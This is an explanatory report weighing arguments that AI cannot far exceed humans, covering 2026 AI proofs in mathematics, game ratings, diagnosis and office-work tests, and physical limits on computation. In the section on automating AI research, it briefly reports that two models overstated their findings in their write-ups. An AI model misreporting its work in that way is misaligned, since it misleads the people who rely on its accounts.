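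The objection shows that the theorem does not limit AI. The proof uses no facts about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "photographs labelled cat or dog" would lead to the same conclusion, yet computers learned to label such photographs years ago. Even a successful proof would cover only machines that *imitate* people, and a program can beat every human at Go without playing like a human.

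### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Arguments from complexity often rely on conjectures, and in October 2026 one of the most widely used turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on/off switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. One rule might require that switch 1 is on, switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on. The question is whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. With 100 switches, there are about 10^30 settings.

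Better methods than trying every setting have existed for decades, but all of them needed 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed fraction δ. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the same is true of every possible method, a claim called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, and hundreds of papers have used it to argue that other problems are hard.

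An AI model at OpenAI found a faster algorithm that disproves the hypothesis, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the result. OpenAI published it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* on 26 October, the same date that appears on Anthropic's own disproof. When the number of rules per switch is limited, both algorithms take about 2^(Cn/√log n) steps, where C is a constant. The formula for all 3-SAT problems has an extra factor of log log n in the exponent. According to the Czech technology site Root.cz, the version that Lean checked for OpenAI gives a slightly slower running time than the paper does, but still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

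Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with an example small enough to follow by hand. There are three switches, each worth 1 when on and 0 when off. One rule is "switch 1 or switch 2 is on", and the other is "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". The task is to count the settings that obey both. Because the rules share switch 2, a computer can't simply count for each rule separately and multiply. The method instead changes the second rule gradually:

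1. In the second rule, replace switch 2 with a blend: (1 − T) times switch 2, plus T times switch 3. At T = 0 the rule is unchanged.
2. Give each rule a score for every setting, which at T = 0 is 1 if the setting obeys the rule and 0 if not. Multiply the two scores and add up the results for all eight settings. At T = 0 this total is the count that the computer wants. As T changes, the total follows a straight line.
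3. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits in two. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3.
4. The slope of the line at T = 1 is −2. Following the line back to T = 0 gives 5, which is the correct count.

Larger puzzles produce curves, which do not split as neatly as straight lines. Most of the proof is devoted to keeping the total computation for these steps below exponential. OpenAI's paper gets its fastest running time from a different method, which combines tables of numbers along a network.

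The improvement grows extremely slowly as the number of switches rises. With 1,000 switches and a limited number of rules for each, trying every setting takes 2^1000 steps. If C is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the new formula gives 2^380, hardly better than the best earlier algorithms, which take about 2^386. If C is 3, it gives 2^1141, which is worse than trying every setting. Even with C equal to 1, a puzzle would need about 10^43 switches before the exponent fell to a tenth of the number of switches.

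The actual constants are much larger. Dias and Lima traced them through OpenAI's proof for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch. The proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's version and compared it with the best earlier algorithms. In a favourable case with as many rules as switches, it outperforms them only beyond about 2^420 rules, or roughly 10^126. A list of that many rules would not fit into the few times 10^122 bits that the observable universe could hold.

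The improvement does matter in theory. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) extends it to every problem for which a machine can check a guessed answer in t steps, and solves each such problem in about 2^(Ct/√log t) steps, though the same hidden constants matter there. Some problems have not benefited in the same way. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples in which the chosen points of a network must all be connected. The usual way of translating this condition into rules about switches produces too many switches for the new algorithms to help.

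Most of the conclusions that relied on ETH survive in slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with a 1990 hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or in 2^(n^c) steps for any other fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with this because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^0.99. ETH implied that finding a round trip through every point of a flat network takes at least roughly 2^√n steps, and the 1990 hypothesis implies nearly the same minimum.

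Neither disproof settles P versus NP, because the new running time is still far above any polynomial. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI as saying that practical improvements will take "significant further research". Experts had relied on this conjecture for 27 years, so the result weakens any claimed ceiling on AI that depends on an unproved hardness conjecture.

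### Limits that have proofs

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is one of the main calculations in AI. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and no method can take fewer than about n², because it must read every entry. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof, published in November 2026, that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4.

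For matrices 10,000 numbers wide, the school method takes about 10^12 steps, while n^(9/4) is 10^9. The actual saving depends on constant factors and how well the method suits real chips. No future machine, however intelligent, will find a method with an exponent of 2.2 that uses the same arithmetic operations. A machine could still find a way to use fewer or smaller matrices, which the theorem does not limit.

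OpenAI also proved a matching limit for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps, and the best possible method of its type takes about n√log n. For a signal with a billion samples, the best method is only about 5.5 times faster, ignoring constant factors.

Proven limits can also be far below a problem's real difficulty. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and column. The determinant subtracts half of these products instead of adding them, and it has a polynomial-time algorithm. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications could calculate the permanent. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of his conjecture.

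According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof gives a minimum number of steps that grows as e^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c. If c is 1, the minimum for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is about 520,000 steps, fewer than the million needed to read the matrix. The best known method takes about 2^1000 steps. The proof guarantees only that the minimum eventually exceeds every polynomial.

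Complexity theorists have long seen this conjecture as practice for P versus NP, but proving it does not settle the larger question. According to Root.cz, Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Such a proof would confirm a widely held belief about worst cases, but it would not show that machines are close to human ability.

### Forecasting a chaotic system

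Weather forecasts lack information that more computing power cannot supply. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printed value, 0.506, where the computer had used 0.506127. The new run gradually diverged from the old one until the two no longer resembled each other. A system in which tiny differences grow like this is called chaotic.

The difference between Lorenz's two simulation runs doubled about every four days. It began at roughly one part in 4,000, which is 12 doublings below full size, so the forecast should have become useless after 12 × 4 = 48 days. Lorenz did find that the runs stopped resembling each other during the second month.

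In general, if errors double every d days, starting with errors k times smaller extends a forecast by

d × log₂ k days.

If forecast errors double every 1.5 days, a plausible rate for large weather systems, data ten times as accurate extends the forecast by 1.5 × 3.3 = 5 days. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports about the same gain in simulations. Adding 30 days would require data about a million times as accurate, because errors double 20 times in that period. A thermometer accurate to half a degree would have to be accurate to half a millionth of a degree, and every other measurement around the world would have to improve by the same factor.

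Better measurements might not extend weather forecasts indefinitely, even with perfect thermometers, because errors double faster in small eddies of air than in large storms. In a standard model of turbulence, the time an error takes to spread to eddies twice as large is proportional to the eddy's size to the power 2/3. Measuring eddies half as large therefore adds only 63% as much time as the previous halving did. These gains add up as 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ..., so they never total more than about 2.7 times the first gain. If the atmosphere behaves like this, forecasts have a time limit that no improvement in the data short of perfection can remove.

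AI has improved forecasts by using existing data better. GenCast, which Google DeepMind described in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), learned from four decades of past weather. It produces a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip and beat the leading European system on 97% of 1,320 measures of accuracy. WeatherNext 2, which Google released in November 2025, was more accurate than GenCast but still forecasts only up to 15 days ahead.

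A machine-learning experiment has challenged the traditional limit of about two weeks on useful weather forecasts. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting data of an earlier DeepMind model until its forecasts matched what had happened. The forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. But the adjustments used knowledge of the later weather, which no forecaster has. The same adjustments reduced errors by at most 21% in a different AI model, so they were partly correcting faults in the first model. Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) found that another AI model did not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, and so could make the weather look more predictable than it is.

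Chaos limits how far ahead a superintelligence could forecast, as it does for people, but not how much better than people it could forecast within that range. A superintelligence could also try to control what it could not predict. John von Neumann, an early computer designer, hoped to control the weather by nudging it at its unstable points. For someone inside a house, a thermostat is an easier solution, because it controls the indoor temperature without a weather forecast.

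### The most intelligent agent on paper

Chess has a perfect strategy that nobody can calculate, and one definition of intelligence has a similar maximum. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence as its average success in every environment that a computer could simulate. The agent takes actions, receives observations and tries to collect rewards. Its score is

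Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, the sum runs over all the environments μ, and V is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is Kolmogorov complexity, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description.

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter had introduced in 2000. It chooses each action as follows:

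1. It considers every program that could have produced everything it has observed so far.
2. It gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2^(−L).
3. It calculates the expected reward of every possible plan, using all of these programs and their weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and starts again.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because that would require identifying which programs run forever without producing their next output, which is the halting problem. AIXI's definition also places it outside the environment it predicts, so nothing inside the universe could be an AIXI agent for the whole universe.

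The maximum score depends on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program differs between languages. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, shows that in some languages AIXI starts out assigning such a high probability to losing all future rewards if it departs from a fixed routine that it never tries anything else. It still has the highest possible score under that language's weights, but may do very badly in most environments. Nobody can calculate a person's score either, so the definition does not show how far people are from the maximum.

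Hutter also described a computable version, which considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. Each decision then takes roughly t × 2^l steps. A program of 500 bits is about as long as 62 characters of text, yet considering all programs of that length would take more than 2^500 steps per decision. As the start of this report showed, a search of that size exceeds the universe's capacity.

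A more practical approximation leaves out most of those programs. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Joel Veness and colleagues limited the agent to a family of simple predictors that a computer can update quickly, and had it sample possible futures instead of working through them all. On an ordinary computer of the time, it learned tic-tac-toe, a small form of poker and a simplified Pac-Man without being given the rules, though its Pac-Man play still had room for improvement.

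## How AI systems already compare with people

Nobody can calculate a person's universal intelligence score, but board games provide a scale that people and machines can share. Chess uses the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. Someone rated D points below their opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A player who is 400 points behind should get about 9 points from 100 games.

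Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating of any person, 2,882, in 2014. The Computer Chess Rating Lists, a volunteer project that runs games between programs, rates the strongest programs above 3,600. At his peak, Carlsen would therefore score fewer than two points in 100 games against them. That figure is rough because the programs earn their ratings against one another, not people, but they would clearly win.

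Speed does not explain all of this lead. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. The program Deep Fritz examined only about 8 million a second when it beat a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006.

Computers took longer to master Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) then described AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil. A larger version later reached a rating of 5,185, while the best human players are rated a little over 3,800 on a similar scale.

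A program can be far better than people on average and still have odd weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to search for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The search revealed that KataGo misjudges large rings of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games against a leading program.

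Even so, chess and Go refute the strongest version of claim (c), that no machine can be much better than people at anything, as does a pocket calculator. They don't refute a more interesting version, that machines excel only at narrow tasks with fixed rules and stay near or below the human level at open-ended intellectual work. Mathematical research is a better test of that version, because finding a proof can take people decades, but a computer can check the finished proof.

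### Four mathematical results from 2026

A square grid of points with one-centimetre spacing has nearly two pairs per point that are exactly one centimetre apart. Some other grids have slightly more, and in 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points on a flat surface does much better than those. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May, using arrangements from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the fractions. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the number of these pairs per point grows by about 1% each time the number of points doubles, which is a factor of 2.7 after 100 doublings. Erdős's conjecture ruled out any steady growth of this kind.

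Nine outside mathematicians read the proof to check it, and shortened it. One of them, Thomas Bloom, explained that people had missed it because finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, think of translating the grid into other number systems, and know a specialised part of number theory. Another, Tim Gowers, was relieved that the model had found a disproof, because patience and trial and error might produce one, whereas proving the conjecture would have needed deep insight.

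The Jacobian conjecture was also disproved in July. It concerns formulas that move points using only addition and multiplication. For example, (x, y) → (x + y², y) slides every point sideways by y². This formula's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere, and a similar formula, (x, y) → (x − y², y), puts every point back. The conjecture was that if a formula's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another formula of this type reverses it.

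Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. Checking it takes only algebra. One calculates the determinant and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means no formula could reverse it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) considered it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample.

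In September OpenAI solved a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. It proved that in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a smooth flow under a smooth force can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the result has no immediate practical consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, at a cost of several million dollars. Another model spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean for checking.

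The agents relied heavily on a method by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many smooth layers of flow to produce the infinite speed. In their version the combined force was not smooth, so it did not meet the terms of the prize, but the agents found a way to keep it smooth.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It limits the error in a formula that predicts how many prime numbers there are below any number x. In October OpenAI proved a weaker result, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8) (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. If we ignore factors that grow slowly, the weaker result limits the error in that count to 10^21, or about 5% of the total. The full hypothesis limits it to roughly √x, or 10^12, less than a billionth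 of the total.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it had made progress on a related problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had developed with Claude in about six weeks. Alpöge chose the general approach, but he wrote in a letter, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

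The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists checked it within a day. They confirmed that every file passed, that the proof used no unproven assumptions, and that its final statement was the Riemann hypothesis. The last check was needed because Lean will also verify a correct proof of the wrong statement. Several independently written programs and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo then repeated the verification.

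Few people had expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of the year. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, may also have been on the way to a proof. His draft is more than 900 pages long but still has gaps.

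### Counting the solved problems

Four famous successes could be unrepresentative. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoided this by ranking open problems on how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. That is at least 68 times the earlier average rate. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, so it is a better measure of AI's effect on mathematics than of what AI can do alone.

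Gowers's distinction between proofs and disproofs does not explain the results either. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

There were also many failures. Leech and colleagues examined OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given its model, a success rate of about 9%. Only 63% of the 372 were complete solutions. Lean certificates accompanied 42% of them, and OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. But a 9% success rate on problems nobody had solved is hardly evidence of a ceiling near the human level, especially since each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average.

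AI systems are ahead partly because they can give attention to more problems. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, contrasts researchers who spend years on a few questions with AI systems that work through whole lists. People might have solved many of these problems if enough of them had tried, but their time was limited, and claim (c) covers speed and patience, among other abilities.

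### How a follower of Deutsch could reply

David Deutsch's argument that people are universal explainers allows machines to be faster than people, as long as people could eventually understand whatever the machines discover. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seemed to challenge this. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as noting that no human yet fully understood it. Just reading it would take a person about 200 days at one line a second without a break.

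A Deutschian could point to the shorter proof that followed. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at the same speed. Rubinstein has since explained the central argument in 15 steps. People have also learned from machines in Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players and found that the players improved after programs overtook them.

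A second reply is that AI has so far solved problems that people posed, and has not shown that it can pose its own. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) cites the Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov for this observation. On its own it proves little, because Andrew Wiles did not pose Fermat's Last Theorem either; it was more than 350 years old when he proved it. But Wiles chose to work on it and could explain why it fascinated him, whereas OpenAI's staff set their agents to work on Navier-Stokes after hearing rumours that rivals had solved one of the prize problems. In Deutsch's own test for general intelligence, a machine must explain why it chose its problem.

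The proofs also draw heavily on earlier human work. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) reports that Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London sees the Riemann proof as largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built. This is true, but human mathematicians rely on the same structures. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof, but his first impression of the November one was that it was completely different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

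Mathematical results cannot settle claim (b), because Deutsch could attribute any person's failure to follow a proof to a lack of time or memory. His supporters cannot defend claim (c) in the same way, because people had failed to solve the unit distance problem for 80 years before OpenAI's model solved it on its own.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, and a doctor has to decide what to find out as well as what to conclude. Microsoft tested its system MAI-DxO on both decisions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design of the test. Each case begins with a short summary of a patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file provides a finding only when asked for it.

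In that first version, doctors were right in 20% of cases, but the comparison was unfair because they could not look anything up, and doctors consult references in practice. In the study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, generalist physicians could use reference materials. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the physicians were right 36% of the time and the AI system 83%. On more typical emergency cases, the physicians scored 47% and the AI system 80%.

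The gap was smaller on ordinary cases but still large, at 33 percentage points compared with 47. Generalists would normally refer the hardest cases to specialists, so the study does not compare the system with the best human performance. The cases were also simulations, so nobody had to examine a patient or notice a symptom missing from the file. Within those limits, the result extends the evidence against claim (c) to a field without formal proofs.

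### Where people still do better

The comparison looks different for work that has no single right answer, which includes much office work. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models on their own jobs, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. They judged the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises the outcome as "not yet". *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

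*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which included newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but again no model met the staff standard on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

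This is good evidence that present systems do not exceed people in every domain. It is much weaker evidence of a limit on future systems, because the best average rose by 17 points between the two rounds. The staff who set the standard are specialists in these tasks, so a model can fall short of them and still do better than most people would. Passing all 11 tasks would have shown only that a model could do 11 kinds of computer work at one organisation, and no set of tests can cover everything people do.

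Other observers describe the same unevenness. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He judges in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition but still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Experimental science may be harder for AI than mathematics because choosing between equally consistent theories requires laboratory experiments. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, without getting a realistic theory of quantum gravity.

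The ability that matters most for Good's intelligence explosion is inventing better ways to build AI, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found AI models far behind people at this. Epoch AI asked two models to improve on existing training methods and compared their results with a recent human invention that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups.

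The target was a successful idea from a field in which many people try many things, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have failed. Still, the experiment tested invention more directly than most benchmarks do. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their scores do not show whether they could have invented it.

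## Estimates of how far machine intelligence can grow before physics stops it

Algorithms, chips and energy will limit how far AI systems can improve, even if these systems become better than people at inventing new AI methods. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much further improvement each allows. They measure improvement in effective compute and set aside human constraints such as regulation. The paper is a rough research note for Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI.

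| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | How much better people learn than AI does, plus room to improve on people |
| Chips | 6 | The distance from present chips to the Landauer limit |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | A larger share of electricity for AI, and far more solar power |
| Energy in space | 9 | The rest of the Sun's output |

The March 2025 figures total 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the whole Sun. A version from February put software at 13, so both totals were one order of magnitude higher.

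### Software

The software estimate starts from how much computation a person needs to learn. Davidson and colleagues use 10^24 FLOP, about what a brain would perform in 30 years at 10^15 FLOP per second. In the February version, they expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to need 10^29 FLOP of training, assuming the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6 were about as capable as a person, people would be five orders of magnitude more efficient at learning than it.

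They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, because a machine could study better material full time and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible way to learn. This gives a range of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

The first step is already out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 models in 2026, and that year's largest data centres can probably support training runs of a little under 10^28 FLOP, which makes the gap about four orders of magnitude instead of five. The estimate of the brain's speed could also be up to 100 times too high or too low.

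The second step is the weakest part of the estimate. Its range covers a factor of 100 million and comes from work that Davidson had not yet published. Taken literally, a gain of 13 orders of magnitude would cut GPT-6's training from 10^29 FLOP to 10^16, which one H100 chip could do in ten seconds. If the model had a billion adjustable numbers, the chip could change each one at most ten million times. Nobody has shown that a system could learn what an adult knows that way, though it may be possible. Even a gain of nine orders of magnitude, the low end of the range, would let one chip train such a system in 28 hours. The human brain is evidence that the first four or five orders of magnitude are possible, but there is no similar example for the rest.

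### Chips and energy

The chip estimate is easier to check. At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An arithmetic step that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses about 8 bits, which Davidson and colleagues round up to 10. That gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They estimate that present chips achieve 10^13, which leaves room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

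That starting point is a little high. Nvidia's B200 performs 2.25 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule and roughly twice as many 8-bit ones, so the gap is closer to 6.8 orders of magnitude. More importantly, chips of the present type can supply only about two of the six orders of magnitude, and the other four need a technology that nobody has built. But six is not a firm maximum, because reversible computing could go beyond the Landauer limit.

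Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could take 100 times that share. They also estimated that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying the two gives a possible increase of about 300,000 times in the energy available to AI, or between five and six orders of magnitude.

AI's share of electricity is the input that goes out of date fastest. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If AI's electricity use has kept pace, it has grown about fivefold since March 2025, and AI's share could now grow only about 20-fold more rather than 100-fold.

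The last nine orders of magnitude come from the Sun, which gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. The physics is simple, but collecting that energy would take enormous construction in space.

### A computer that runs on the whole Sun

The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^26 watts. At 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, a computer that used all of it would perform

3.8 × 10^26 × 3 × 10^19 ≈ 10^46 FLOP per second.

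If each brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, that equals 10^31 brains, or more than 10^21 for every person alive. Even with chips no more efficient than the B200, the Sun could power the equivalent of nearly 10^24 brains.

The solar computer's speed is still far below Lloyd's limit for a single kilogram, 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Even if each FLOP counts as 4,400 elementary operations, as in a B200, the solar computer reaches only 5 × 10^49 operations per second, about a tenth of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd's imaginary laptop is faster because it reuses its energy and erases almost nothing. A machine that erases bits at every step is limited by its energy supply or cooling long before it comes near Lloyd's bounds.

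Heat also determines the solar computer's size. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so to radiate the Sun's whole output from its outer surface, the machine would have to be a shell 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. A signal would take nearly half an hour to cross it. At 30 kelvin, erasing a bit takes a tenth of the energy, so the machine could erase ten times as many bits with the same power, but it would have to be 100 times as wide, and signals would take about two days to cross. Like Lloyd's one-litre laptop, it would be useful mainly for problems that split into independent parts.

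### Dettmers and the cost of moving data

Some researchers expect much earlier limits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, who researches AI efficiency at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues that most forecasts of AGI and superintelligence ignore the physical side of computing. His main objection, extracted in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), is that people discuss hardware improvements like philosophical thought experiments when "computation is physical".

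Dettmers's argument in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) is about memory. An ordinary computer stores numbers in one place and calculates with them in another, so the processor often has to wait for data. Faster arithmetic doesn't help if the data doesn't arrive sooner. He also expects diminishing returns from further scaling and no more meaningful improvement in GPUs, the chips that run most AI.

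On the same podcast, Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, replied that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his figures. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak speed, and systems answering users often use less than 10%. Fu adds that current models were trained on older hardware, so they don't show what the newest chips can do. Together AI sells computing services and has an interest in this view, but the possible gain is easy to calculate. Going from 20% to 100% would give a factor of five, and from 5% to 100% a factor of 20. A gain of about one order of magnitude would be useful, but recent rates of growth would soon use it up.

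Readers of Dettmers also objected that he considers only one kind of hardware. One mentioned memristors, components that store a number as an electrical resistance and can multiply by it without moving it. Another pointed out that the brain uses slow signals and very little power, so it must work quite differently from present chips.

In an earlier online comment, Dettmers used the brain to argue the opposite. He wrote that it packs in many orders of magnitude more computation than any classical computer people will ever design, and that a silicon copy would overheat. The size of the brain's advantage depends on how fast it computes. If it performs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second on 20 watts, which is Carlsmith's range, it is somewhere between four times less efficient than a B200 and 2,000 times more efficient. A machine can make up for low density or low efficiency by being larger.

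Dettmers may well be right that GPUs can't improve much more. But if chips never improved again, we would lose six of the 23 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues find on Earth, leaving 17. For the ceiling to be near the human level, diminishing returns would have to cancel nearly all of those 17. In the year after Dettmers wrote, AI systems running on this kind of hardware solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics.

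### Waste heat and building sites

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect the Earth's capacity to absorb heat to become the main bottleneck within decades, ahead of data and money. All the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. Solar and wind power only redirect energy already arriving from the Sun, but fossil and nuclear power release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel.

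Zhu and Zhu give no figure for the limit, but a rough one is easy to calculate. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Adding 1% to the heat therefore raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.7 °C. Melting ice and extra water vapour would increase the warming. The added 1% is 1.2 × 10^15 watts, about 350 times the world's present electricity use.

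The Earth-based estimate by Davidson and colleagues implies 1 to 3 × 10^15 watts for AI. Generating that much power with nuclear reactors would directly warm the planet by about 0.6 to 1.8 °C. Solar panels would avoid most of this warming, though panels in deserts would absorb some sunlight that the sand would have reflected. Waste heat therefore restricts the choice of energy source more than it lowers the estimate of five orders of magnitude. Zhu and Zhu reasonably warn that the climate could change abruptly past some threshold, but they don't estimate that threshold.

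Moving data centres into orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth. Space has no air or water to carry heat off, so a data centre there can only radiate it. A flat panel at 300 kelvin that radiates from both sides would need to cover just over one square kilometre for each gigawatt of heat. Zhu and Zhu add that the computers would have to work long enough to make up for the heat of the rocket launches.

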